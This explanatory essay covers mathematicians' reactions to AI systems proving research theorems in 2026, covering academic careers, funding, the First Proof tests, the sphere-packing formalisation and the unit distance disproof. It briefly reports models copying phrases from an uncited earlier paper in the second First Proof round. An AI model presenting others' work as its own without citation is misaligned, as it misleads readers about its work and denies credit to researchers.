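# How mathematicians and other academics have reacted to AI-generated research, and what they fear for academic posts

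## How mathematicians earned credit and posts before AI

Research mathematicians study open questions about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, and settle them by proof. In 2026 AI systems began to prove research-level theorems, some of which resolved famous open problems, and mathematicians disagreed about how to respond. Whether AI helps or displaces human work depends partly on the purpose of that work and on how the profession had been deciding who got credit and jobs.

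### Proofs, papers and checking

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from things mathematicians already accept. A statement with a proof is a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that someone has good reason to believe but nobody has proved. Whoever finds a proof usually writes a paper and posts it online, most often on the free server arXiv, as a preprint, a public version that no journal has yet reviewed. The date matters because credit, which mathematicians call priority, goes to the first person to prove a result. The author then submits the paper to a journal, and the editor asks one or more specialists, the referees, to check the argument and judge how interesting it is. The referees can easily take a year to answer.

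Mathematicians tend to believe a result before referees have finished checking it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American topologist William Thurston gave the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. As a graduate student, Thurston had found that specialists knew certain published theorems were false and relied on other facts that nobody had written down. He thought people were poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak. In his view, the reliability of mathematics comes from a community of people who think critically about the ideas, with the papers as support.

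Thurston thought in 1994 that fully formal proofs were out of reach and mostly irrelevant for the time being, though worth pursuing. Such proofs are now routine enough to matter. They can be written in Lean, a programming language. The user writes a statement and its proof, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts them only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted.

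The kernel checks whether the argument is valid, but a person still has to read the formal statement to check that it means what its author intended. If someone mistranslates a hypothesis so that nothing can satisfy it, the kernel will accept any conclusion from it. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician working in Kyoto, stresses in the essay *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that no machine certifies that a statement says what somebody meant.

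A Lean check also doesn't show that anyone understands the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes a case from early that year. The startup Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's prizewinning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, producing about 200,000 lines of Lean. The people who maintain Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, were angry. They had been formalising the same work for years, and the new code had no clean definitions that anyone could reuse. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing step "canonization", which means turning a one-off formal proof into general library mathematics. This often requires changing the definitions and sometimes even the statement. Bessis adds that Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first, so nobody had much to gain by doing that slower work. His account is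 partisan, but it shows how giving credit to whoever is first can leave useful work undone, even when the proof is correct.

### The career ladder

The usual route to a permanent research job starts with a doctorate, followed by one or more postdocs, which are fixed-term research jobs of one to three years. The next step is a tenure-track post, which becomes permanent if the university's review goes well. Applicants for each job send a list of papers, a statement of research plans and letters of recommendation from established mathematicians. The letters matter a lot because a hiring committee seldom has an expert in every applicant's specialty and has to rely on the letter writers to judge how good the theorems are. Thurston listed recommendation letters, grades, referees' reports, invitations and prizes among the many ratings in "a fiercely competitive system".

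Being first to prove a result matters more for young mathematicians because their contracts are short. A postdoc on a three-year contract typically applies for the next job early in the third year, which leaves about two years to prove something that recommenders can praise in their letters. If another group publishes the same result first, which is known as scooping, a tenured professor loses some credit, but a postdoc may lose the main result in a job application.

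Tenure-track posts are scarce relative to the number of new doctorates. US universities awarded 2,010 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2019, a high of 2,247 in 2022 and 2,093 in 2024, according to *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The latest readily available hiring report from the American Mathematical Society (AMS) covers only 2018–2019. In that report, *Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition during 2018–2019*, Jahan, Barr and colleagues (2022) estimated from a survey of departments that 945 tenure-track positions were open and 735 were filled.

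| Tenure-track positions, US, 2018–19 | Doctoral mathematics departments | Master's and bachelor's departments | Statistics and biostatistics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 318 | 476 | 151 | 945 |
| Filled | 245 | 383 | 107 | 735 |
| Filled by new doctorates | 23 | 146 | 40 | 209 |
| Filled from a postdoc | 120 | 81 | 35 | 236 |

The ratio of two new doctorates for every opening understates the competition, because new doctorates also compete with earlier cohorts and with people who already hold faculty jobs. Those more experienced applicants took 526 of the 735 posts. In the departments that train doctoral students, where most research careers are made, only 23 of the 245 hires came straight from a doctorate, and about half came from a postdoc. Jahan and colleagues also counted 389 new postdoc hires in the same cycle, against 236 tenure-track hires who had been postdocs the year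 before. These two numbers do not give a success rate, since some of the 389 were presumably on a second or third postdoc, but they do show that candidates accumulate at the postdoc stage.

NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* records the plans reported by 811 people who earned US doctorates in mathematics proper in 2024. Of these, 40.7% had a definite postdoc, 27.4% had a definite job, and 29.6% were still looking. Fewer than two thirds of the definite jobs were academic, and under a third of the academic ones were tenure-track, so roughly 43 of the 811, or one in twenty, had a definite tenure-track job. Some of those still looking will have found a position after they answered.

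Universities in the United States hired about as many new doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024 as in 2004, but academic jobs became a much smaller share of first jobs. Leaving out postdocs, a note in NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* lists 256 academic jobs out of 350 in 2004 and 260 out of 675 in 2024. The academic share fell from 73% to 39%, the steepest drop of any science or engineering field, because nearly all the growth was outside universities, much of it in industry. The job market did tighten between 2023 and 2024, when the share of new doctorates in mathematics and statistics with any definite commitment fell by six percentage points, before the funding cuts of 2025 and before AI systems were proving research theorems.

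Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, built a simple model of how people move from doctorates to faculty posts in the United States. Each year's vacancies equal the number of faculty multiplied by the fraction who retire or leave, and the number of hires is the smaller of the number of vacancies and the number of available candidates. When candidates outnumber vacancies, more doctorates don't lead to more professors, because every extra graduate who wants an academic job joins the postdoc pool until a post opens or the person gives up. In their simulations, the long-run outcome depended mainly on how fast faculty leave and how many posts universities offer, and much less on how many doctorates they award.

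Part of this result follows directly from the model's assumption that hires never exceed departures, which prevents the faculty from growing. Babasola and colleagues also chose their formula for a postdoc's chance of promotion because it behaves sensibly, rather than estimating it from hiring records. The model can therefore help explain why there is a queue, but it can't be used to predict the queue's length. The mechanism fits the AMS data well enough. Jahan and colleagues report that deaths and retirements removed about 1.7% of faculty a year in doctoral departments between 2014 and 2019, which is slow turnover for a profession that produces two thousand new doctorates annually.

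### Federal money in 2025

Mathematicians need few instruments, so their grants mostly pay for stipends, postdoc salaries, workshops and travel. In the United States, most of the money comes through the National Science Foundation (NSF), and that funding became unreliable in 2025. By 21 May, the NSF had awarded $32 million in mathematics grants, against a ten-year average of $113 million by the same date, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. The agency had also revoked more than $14 million in promised funding. The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants. Its chief executive, John Meier, told the magazine that some applicants could not confirm that they had lost their funding because their NSF contacts had stopped replying.

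AMS leaders expected young mathematicians to suffer most, because fellowships, postdoc positions and conference travel were all being cut. At least a dozen NSF summer research programmes for undergraduates, each typically paying for eight to ten students, also lost their funding early in the year, according to CMS Notes' *The Trump administration's impact on mathematics* (2025).

For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House requested $56.8 million for the NSF's mathematics division, a 77% cut from about $248 million, according to Pierson (2025) in *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments*, a running log kept for the American Statistical Association. The administration also requested a two-thirds cut to the NSF's mathematical and physical sciences as a whole. Congress rejected cuts on that scale and settled on $8.75 billion for the agency, close to its earlier level.

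The NSF was still awarding grants more slowly than usual in 2026. In May, UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2026), cited a count by the nonprofit Grant Witness showing that the NSF had made fewer than half as many awards as by the same month in 2025. In the earth-science magazine *Eos*, van Deelen cited a lower figure from the same group, one eighth as many new grants as in 2025, on a budget only 3% smaller. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and both cover all sciences. By either count, postdocs had reasons to worry about jobs in 2026 that had nothing to do with AI, and any attempt to measure AI's effect on hiring has to separate it from the effect of fewer grants.

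### Thurston's case for understanding

Thurston's 1994 essay is now the one mathematicians usually cite when they argue about AI, but he wrote it in response to two other mathematicians, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. They had complained that speculative work was getting credit that belonged to proof, and wanted the profession to recognise speculating and proving as separate roles. One of their examples was Thurston's own geometrization theorem, on the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. So, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, Thurston was also defending his own work, which people who quote the essay often forget.

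Thurston began by arguing that it is better to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that theorems are their output. He based this partly on the reception of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a massive computer calculation. On Thurston's reading, few people seriously doubted the result, but many were unhappy because they still wanted a proof that a person could understand.

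Understanding is also harder to convey in writing than in conversation. A specialist can often explain the idea of a new proof to another in the same subfield in minutes. A talk to the subfield takes an hour, and the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. Outsiders may never get through it. Thurston argued that a theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it, and that a system that rewards people with "theorem-credits" undervalues everyone who helps the idea spread. He compared it to judging footballers only by the goals they score.

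By his own account, Thurston early in his career proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the area. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and graduate students stopped coming. Thurston did not think the questions had run out. He blamed his papers, which were too hard for newcomers to follow, and the credit system. People wanted to understand the subject for themselves, but they also needed to prove theorems of their own to earn credit.

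When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent out notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. He concentrated on explaining how he thought and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Others had room to earn credit, and the field thrived. These are one man's recollections of two fields, with no control group. But the foliations episode is the nearest case on record, before AI, of a single very fast prover causing young mathematicians to leave an area, even though work in that area was unfinished.

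Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they granted that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but thought he had steered the discussion away from the main issue, which was honest labelling of what is proved and a reliable written record. They thought his account of understanding described what a teacher might want for students. The two sides disagreed over whether it is worse for a field to have sound records that few people understand or a lively shared understanding with gaps in the record.

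### Bessis and the theorem economy

Bessis, a former research mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, argued in 2026 that the profession's rewards fit poorly with the goal of understanding. He describes an unwritten "honor code" under which "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative" and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. The attitude is old. Bessis quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

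Bessis's main example is his own career. He considers his best idea to be a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. A different paper, which used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, permanently raised his standing. He writes that the David who solved the conjecture was "a social parasite" on the David who found the definitions. Another of his results never became a paper. He announced it in a remark on a conference slide, and later concluded that by claiming it he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

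Bessis thinks the code had its merits. Theorems are hard to fake, so rewarding them limited favouritism and gave committees something firm to judge. A person could also rarely prove a major conjecture without inventing new concepts, so rewarding the theorem rewarded the concepts too. He worries that AI breaks this link by producing proofs without the concepts. This was partly a forecast, because he was writing in spring 2026, when the test problems that AI had solved were, by his own description, closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers. Collas, writing from inside the university in August, after much larger AI results, reached a similar conclusion. He argues that funders pay for theorems, which he calls the residue of the work, and that nobody has worked out how to pay for the understanding.

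Neither author offers data on what hiring committees reward. A commenter on Bessis's essay, writing as "a humble math professor", had not seen colleagues cling to this honour code, and thought that not trying to settle age-old conjectures might be the reason. That explanation is consistent with the AMS figures, which show that half of the tenure-track openings in 2018–19 were in departments without a doctoral programme, where teaching is usually a larger part of the job.

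The incentives to prove new theorems are harder to ignore for mathematicians who want to explain and simplify existing work. Thurston admitted that his own standing had freed him from the need to seek more credit, and Bessis remarks that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, leaves its holder free to say anything. A postdoc who spends a year writing a good survey or simplifying someone else's proof still has to explain to the next hiring committee why they have no new theorem.

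## From early forecasts to the first research tests, 2000 to spring 2026

### Gowers's golden age

In 2000 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, published an essay with a section called "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?". It imagines a conversation between a mathematician and a computer, set two to three decades in the future. The mathematician asks whether a set containing a fixed fraction of the whole numbers up to N must have three evenly spaced members once N is large enough. The computer says yes, because the spacing could be zero. After a rebuke, it proposes an induction that doesn't help, then builds an example and notices that it resembles the Cantor set, a well-known fractal. Gowers wanted his computer to be very helpful without doing "anything particularly clever". Kontorovich (2025), writing in September, reprints part of the conversation in *The Shape of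 Math To Come* and finds it eerily similar to talking with a chatbot.

Gowers described a golden age in which computers would take over the routine work and people would still supply the deep ideas. He added that it was "unlikely to last for long", in a passage that The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reprints. He thought that at some point in the century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform pure research completely.

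The first half of this timetable was about right. In April 2026, Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) announced in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that the golden age was beginning, and gave their own paper as an example. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The graphs they studied contain no group of s points that are all joined to each other and no group of t points with no lines between them, but adding or removing any line produces such a group. In 1982 mathematicians knew of four of these graphs and asked whether there were others. The new paper proves that there are infinitely many.

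ChatGPT-5.1 Pro wrote code that found most of the examples. With some steering from the researchers, it then found a formula that fitted all nine they had, but couldn't prove it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, they tried again, and the model found a proof with essentially no human guidance. Google's Gemini wrote a more detailed version, which Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned into more than 1,000 lines of Lean. The human share of the work shrank from one ChatGPT release to the next, so the paper illustrates Gowers's warning as well as his golden age. Gowers had allowed a century for the second stage. Within weeks of the paper, on 20 May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports.

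Later forecasters were more specific about dates. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) reports a "dramatic" prediction by the computer scientist Christian Szegedy that computers would beat people at finding and proving new theorems by 2030. That prediction no longer looks dramatic. At the end of 2021 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, wrote in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that he expected tools within ten years that would help mathematicians prove theorems. He also told his colleagues that computers "will not be putting us out of a job". This was an enthusiast's view, since Buzzard is a leading advocate of Lean, but the tools came in about half the time he allowed. In 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in research by 2026, and The Decoder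 judges that he was right.

### The Olympiad results of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for some of the world's best school students. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems, and few mathematicians had expected them to improve so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Two years earlier, Kontorovich notes, no AI system could earn a single point. In 2024 a pair of Google DeepMind systems came within a point of gold. Gowers found one of them, AlphaProof, "well beyond what I thought was state of the art", in a reaction quoted by the research group Epoch AI.

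Many mathematicians still thought the Olympiad scores were weak evidence of how well AI could do research. Whoever sets an Olympiad problem knows the answer and knows that a gifted teenager can find it in a few hours, whereas a researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true or whether any existing method can settle it.

Research arguments are also much longer. Kontorovich calculated that if a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a 1,000-step proof correctly is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them along the way, but the strongest systems of 2026 had other models checking every answer. Kontorovich himself expected models to manage longer arguments. His more lasting objection was about trust. He said he would not rely on a system that wrote 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct,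 because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with Lean proofs.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak remarked that the machines' success revealed more about the competitions than about the machines. His former doctoral student Jacob Tsimerman asked what an AI would have to do for Sarnak to take it seriously. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) records this exchange and a test that Sarnak had proposed in a lecture in January 2025. A system with no outside data or theory would have to determine whether a conjecture that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan made about a century ago is true. Sarnak expected the system to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people developed over decades. This is a demanding test of whether a machine can create theory, but no postdoc works under that restriction, so a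 system could fail it and still compete with postdocs to prove theorems.

The Olympiad led mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone to try them. Ernest Ryu, who works on optimisation at UCLA, spent evenings in October 2025 on a question that the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov had left open in 1983, whether a fast method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful pieces. Ryu checked each one and fed the correct parts back. He solved a simplified case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full problem a few days later. He told Quanta Magazine that a top optimisation journal would have accepted the result even if AI had played no part in it. He has since gone on leave to work at OpenAI.

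Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians had meanwhile tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer for 23 of them and equalled it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have matched any one of these results with a few months' work. The test is better evidence than most from the period because the team also reported its failures. Tao warned that AI models' successes were generally scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures".

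### First Proof

By early 2026 most accounts of AI doing research came from companies that sold it. Daniel Spielman, a Yale mathematician, said the resulting papers came across "as a bit of an advertisement". Models also tended to reproduce forgotten proofs from the literature as if they were new. Spielman and ten other mathematicians, including a Fields medallist, responded with a test called First Proof. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) described the test at its launch.

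On 5 February the group posted ten questions that had come up in its members' own research. The questions were lemmas, small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one and seldom publish separately. The members had already answered them with proofs of about five pages, which they had not published, so no model could have seen a solution in its training data. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form to show that the answers existed without revealing them, and planned to release the key just before midnight on 13 February. Anyone could enter, using any system.

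Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models had proved two of the ten in the group's own trials beforehand. During the week, amateurs and professionals who linked several public models together added one more. OpenAI's entry appeared to get five right. Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind, appeared to get six, although experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies solved perhaps eight, at least partially. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected less, but he also pointed out that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make hard-to-spot mistakes in tedious calculations.

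The gap between three and eight might have come from better unreleased models, better ways of making models check each other, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said its answers involved no human intervention, but outsiders could not verify that because the companies had tested their own models.

For the second round, in June 2026, First Proof ran the systems itself and accepted only publicly available models. Ten researchers in a wide range of specialities each supplied one solved but unpublished question, and about 30 anonymous specialists judged the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers paid the graders and brought them to Harvard to do in two days what normally takes half a year or more. A proof passed if a journal would accept it with small revisions. The scores are given as ranges because a few answers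 were borderline.

Four systems took part, and OpenAI was the only large company to enter. Its ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. A group from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University had the best score, six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but, when the model got stuck, let it consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that a UCLA system came second and one from Princeton fourth. No system solved the remaining three problems. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, thought these lay further from anything in the literature but were not necessarily harder.

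Castelvecchi's headline needs careful reading, since no person sat the test. The rules required every question to come with a human proof, so people started with ten out of ten, and each of them had answered only one question, in their own speciality and with no deadline. The rule about public models also excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. First Proof was therefore a good measure of the AI that a working mathematician could buy in June 2026, but not of what AI labs could do. The unit distance result had come out three weeks earlier, from a model that no outsider could use.

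Round two also gave the first careful record of how the models use other people's work. Several of them solved the second problem by adapting an earlier paper on a similar question. They copied some of its phrases line by line and never cited it. Williams said that if a human had done this, "one might call it plagiarism". A postdoc's career can depend on such citations, and a proof can pass Lean's checks without including any.

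Philanthropic foundations and major AI companies funded the round, the companies through unrestricted donations. This is awkward, because the project tests the industry's models and began partly as an answer to its advertising. Anthropic gave money but entered no model. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team, was more worried about money going from researchers to AI companies. Some wrong answers had cost almost $1,000 in model fees, and he feared that grant proposals would come to include large budget lines for AI companies. He had earlier said that a main purpose of First Proof was to be able to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years.

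### The sphere-packing formalisation

While First Proof was testing proofs in ordinary language, the AI company Math Inc. finished a large formal proof that a group of mostly early-career researchers had been building. David Bessis described this case, and *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), dated 3 March, gives a fuller and calmer account. Jeremy Avigad knew the people involved, and he directs an institute at Carnegie Mellon University that exists to help mathematicians adopt AI and proof checkers.

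The project began in early 2024, when Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student from Imperial College, met Maryna Viazovska in Lausanne. They set out to formalise her proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, using Lean. The team first wrote a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides a proof into pieces small enough to formalise. Two more researchers, Chris Birkbeck and Seewoo Lee, joined that summer, and in the autumn the project became the basis of Hariharan's master's thesis. Viazovska reported on progress at a conference in Cambridge in July 2025, and the team then invited the public to contribute.

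That autumn volunteers met weekly online. Several AI startups asked for problems to test their products on, and the team accepted AI-written code and revised it to its own standard. Math Inc. contributed in November and then stopped communicating. A few weeks before Avigad wrote, Hariharan, by then a first-year doctoral student, came to his office looking pale. He had learned that the company was using its system, Gauss, to complete the whole proof by itself. Gauss later verified the 24-dimensional theorem as well, without further input from the team.

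Avigad calls this "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from Matt Ballard. The team had been using AI gladly, and nobody objected to having the proof, but the announcement worried them. Gauss had worked from almost two years of planning and partial code, and a press release about an AI triumph would have unfairly left out the people who supplied them. The team also worried, as Bessis did, that the company would declare the project done and leave nobody a reason to tidy the code. Avigad calls the formalisation on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use.

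Math Inc. eventually agreed with the project leaders on announcements that credited the team, and promised to help bring the code up to standard publicly. Avigad found the community "cautiously optimistic" in March, a milder account than Bessis's. The settlement depended on the company's goodwill, because no rule obliged Math Inc. to tell anyone what it was doing, and the team had published its blueprint and code so that others could build on them.

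In the same month, Klowden and Tao (2026) argued in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check any line. By this they meant whether it explains why the result holds and where the difficulty lies. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. Klowden and Tao foresaw a flood of papers that are correct and new but build no intuition in their authors or readers. They also imagined a sharper division of labour, in which some mathematicians would mainly run AI assistants under the direction of a senior colleague. These mathematicians would find it hard to show a hiring committee an idea of their own.

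Two of their judgements about the technology soon looked outdated. They wrote that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it and was too tedious to do systematically, but Gauss was already undermining that claim. They also wrote that deep conjectures were beyond the reach of a fully autonomous AI, and the unit distance result came less than three months later.

### Answers to a worried student

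In February 2026 a student who hoped to become a researcher wrote to several mathematicians and computer scientists. The student liked mathematics and physics, but saw the models improving every day and feared that they would "render us useless". The student also asked whether science would lose some of its magic if a machine solved problems much better than people. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow printed the letter and his answer in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026). Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, had apparently received the same letter, and Fortnow quotes the reply that Hairer gave to the New York Times. Hairer believed mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept.

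Fortnow did not disagree about the present, but he noted that AI was improving quickly. A few months earlier he would have said that AI had never proved a new theorem, and that was no longer true. He compared the models of February to an early-stage graduate student. He thought they might never produce new ideas, or might get so good that a conjecture they couldn't settle would not be worth a person's time. He expected something in between, arriving "slower rather than faster", and advised the student to go into mathematics but "be ready to pivot". An anonymous commenter said more bluntly that the student needed a plan B, since Washington was also cutting research money.

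Progress outpaced Fortnow's forecast within the year. In September an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, solving a problem with a million-dollar prize after 88 hours of work by some ten thousand software agents. Hairer's claim is harder to judge. Nature reported that in the spring Liam Price, who had no mathematical training and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve one of Erdős's problems by a strategy that surprised specialists. But in August Gowers, whom Gamburd quotes, still saw mostly counterexamples, which the systems had found through wide knowledge and by trying approaches that people would think unlikely to work. Whether any of this amounted to a new idea was therefore still open to argument that summer. The answer mattered less than Hairer supposed, because the conclusion that mathematics was safe assumed that settling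 famous questions required new concepts, and the systems were settling such questions anyway.

In March 2026, a doctoral student at Berkeley who was about to start a postdoc offered peers similar reassurance, but only for the time being. In its summary, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) advises readers not to worry too much if they are reading it that month. At that point no AI had solved a major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of. The essay recommends that students whose thesis problem is solved by a model learn from its proof, then try harder problems until they reach one it can't solve. That works only while some of those problems are within a student's ability. The student expected models to produce work at the level of many doctoral theses by 2030, and regretted that the versions that were good at research cost $200 a month.

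Litt wrote "Mathematics in the Library of Babel" in response to the First Proof results, and the essay circulated widely that spring. In it he imagines an extreme case, a library written by superintelligent AIs that holds every possible proof, so that a mathematician who walked in could never write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", since their job is to understand things and the library would be full of things to understand. "My job wouldn't even change at all", he told Scientific American. He expected to be doing his best work in five years' time.

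Later results cannot make this argument outdated, as they did Fortnow's, because Litt already assumes that machines can do everything. He answers the student's question about magic, and Thurston would probably have agreed with him. The student had also asked whether researchers would still have a role, and the library is less comforting on that question. Nobody in it can be the first to prove anything, so committees can no longer use priority, their main evidence for choosing among applicants.

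In his essay, Avigad was already sure that AI would soon prove theorems better than people, and he asked why universities employ mathematicians at all. One reason is that some students enjoy the subject enough to major in it, and they may enjoy it less if it turns into querying a machine. A bigger reason is that mathematicians teach engineers, economists and computer scientists. AI can already do the homework in those courses, and engineering departments may stop sending students to courses that don't teach them to use it. Colleagues often reminded Avigad that professional chess survived the chess engine. He replied that schools don't require children to play chess for thirteen years, and that it is hard to make a living as a chess tutor. He thought demand for mathematicians' teaching would hold up for a while, but that "when the bottom falls out, it will be hard to recover", and he wanted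 mathematicians to take charge of the technology themselves.

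## The Leiden Declaration, June 2026

Jeremy Avigad wanted mathematicians to take charge of the technology, and sixteen academics had been trying to do so since autumn 2025 by drafting a joint statement on AI in mathematics. On 20 May 2026, before they could release it, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

### The unit distance disproof

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that a straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that rescaling the grid gives more. Each point well inside a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5 steps, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If 5 steps become the unit of length, there are about 6n pairs. A length that occurs in more directions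 gives even more pairs, and the best choice gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Nobody yet knows the true maximum. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, points out that the best upper bound is still n^(4/3), from 1984.

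The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They factor into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do, and a length occurs in many directions when its square has many suitable prime factors. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system, while the model kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. The model's construction projects the lattice points in a bounded region onto the plane so that certain steps between them always have length one. The number of points and the number of such steps both grow exponentially with the dimension, so the number of pairs at distance one is at least the number of points raised to a fixed power greater than one.

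*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published alongside its announcement, contains a shorter proof and signed comments from the nine mathematicians who wrote it. Earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had been easy to dismiss because few people had tried the problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton combinatorialist, believed that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, had put it in a top ten on 16 April to show that not all of them were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but did not expect this result a month later. Gowers would have recommended the AI-generated proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and thought no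 earlier AI-generated proof came close. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself, and not only as a sign of what was coming.

Gowers heard the news on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening thinking it might soon "be all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. In this case, one hint would be "look for a counterexample" and another would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and he guessed that the full list was fairly short. He admitted he was "speculating wildly", and he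 did not expect AI to be limited to such proofs for long.

Sawin explained that people had missed the construction because any single larger number system gives the same count as Erdős's, so a person who tries the obvious generalisation sees no reason to continue. The count improves only when the systems keep growing. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of growing systems, but found them "very scary" because the approach takes a lot of time and often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believed the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. Nobody can test that, but it fits Bloom's explanation that the model kept going where a person would have given up. A postdoc with two years to produce a result can seldom spend that long on an approach that often fails.

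The nine also had complaints. Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work, and pointed out that one success does not show how often AI claims a proof and is wrong. Victor Wang named three mathematicians, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose papers the model had probably drawn on. He asked whether they had expected an AI to turn their work into headlines, possibly with large financial consequences. The original paper listed its author only as "OpenAI". A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) wrote that a graduate student who had achieved the same result would now be a celebrity.

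The proof was soon beyond doubt, because by June *Beyond the Library* (2026) had a Lean version of 14,831 lines that assumed only two older published theorems. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

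### What the authors wrote

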